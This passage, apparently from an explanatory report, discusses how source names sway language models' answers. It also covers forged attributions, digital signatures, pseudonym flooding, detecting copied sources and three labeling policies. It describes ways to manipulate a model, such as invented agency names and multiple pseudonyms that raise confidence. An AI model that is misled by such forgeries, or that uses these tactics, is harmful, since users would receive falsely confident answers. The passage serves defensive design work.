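A source's name influences models even when nothing shows that it is genuine. Schuster and colleagues used the names of invented government agencies, and these still changed the models' answers. But a famous name does not always help. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because identical text from three rival outlets looked suspicious.

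In the worked example, a good source's genuine reports are right 90% of the time. Suppose one in five reports under that source's name is forged, and every forged report is wrong. Reports under the name are then right 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the time. A reader who initially gives the reported answer a 25% probability and doesn't suspect forgery will still raise it to 90%. If a third of the reports are forged, reports under the name are right 60% of the time, the same as the reader's own answers.

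A digital signature can prevent someone from forging a source's name. The source uses a secret key to produce a code for each document, and anyone can check the code without knowing the key. If the key stays secret, a valid signature shows that the key's holder signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. The developer should run this check outside the language model and show the model only names that pass, because a forged document can itself contain the word "verified".

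A signature can't show that a document is right. The good source in the example is wrong 10% of the time, and its signature doesn't distinguish those errors from its true statements. A signature also can't show when a source with an excellent record has become unreliable. It doesn't establish independence either, since three newspapers can each sign the same mistaken agency story. To avoid counting that story three times, the reader needs a record of where each newspaper got its information. Even complete records would not show that a claim is right, because ten independent reports can repeat the same error, as Metales and colleagues note.

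### How the three policies compare

Real names are the easiest to exploit when nobody verifies them, but they also make some kinds of dependence between sources easier to find. Among 150 pairs of articles that Metales and colleagues' program had flagged as copies, 52 carried the same agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Looking up an outlet's owner requires knowing which outlet it is, so a model that sees only "Source 7" and "Source 12" cannot do it.

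Stable pseudonyms reveal when a source repeats itself under one name, and signatures can protect pseudonyms from forgery as well as they protect real names. But one party can still use many pseudonyms. If the reader treats each new pseudonym as an average source, three of them can raise the reader's confidence in a claim to 96%, just as three anonymous reports can. A developer can limit this by giving new pseudonyms little weight until they have a track record, although honest newcomers then also have to wait to be trusted.

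Records can also expose pseudonyms that copy each other. When two independent sources both miss a four-option question, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time if their errors are random, while copies always do. Five matching errors in a row therefore favour copying by 3⁵, or 243, to 1. Real errors are less random, and at the 87% rate of matching errors in the Colombian law test, five matches favour copying by only 2 to 1. But sources that share so many errors should count for little more than one source, whether or not they copy each other.

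The no-label policy leaves no names to forge, but it gives the model the least protection against repeated claims. A developer can make up for much of this weakness by grouping reports by origin and owner, keeping one from each group, and then removing the names. The model would still judge the remaining reports by their content, but its accuracy would depend on a grouping it could not inspect.
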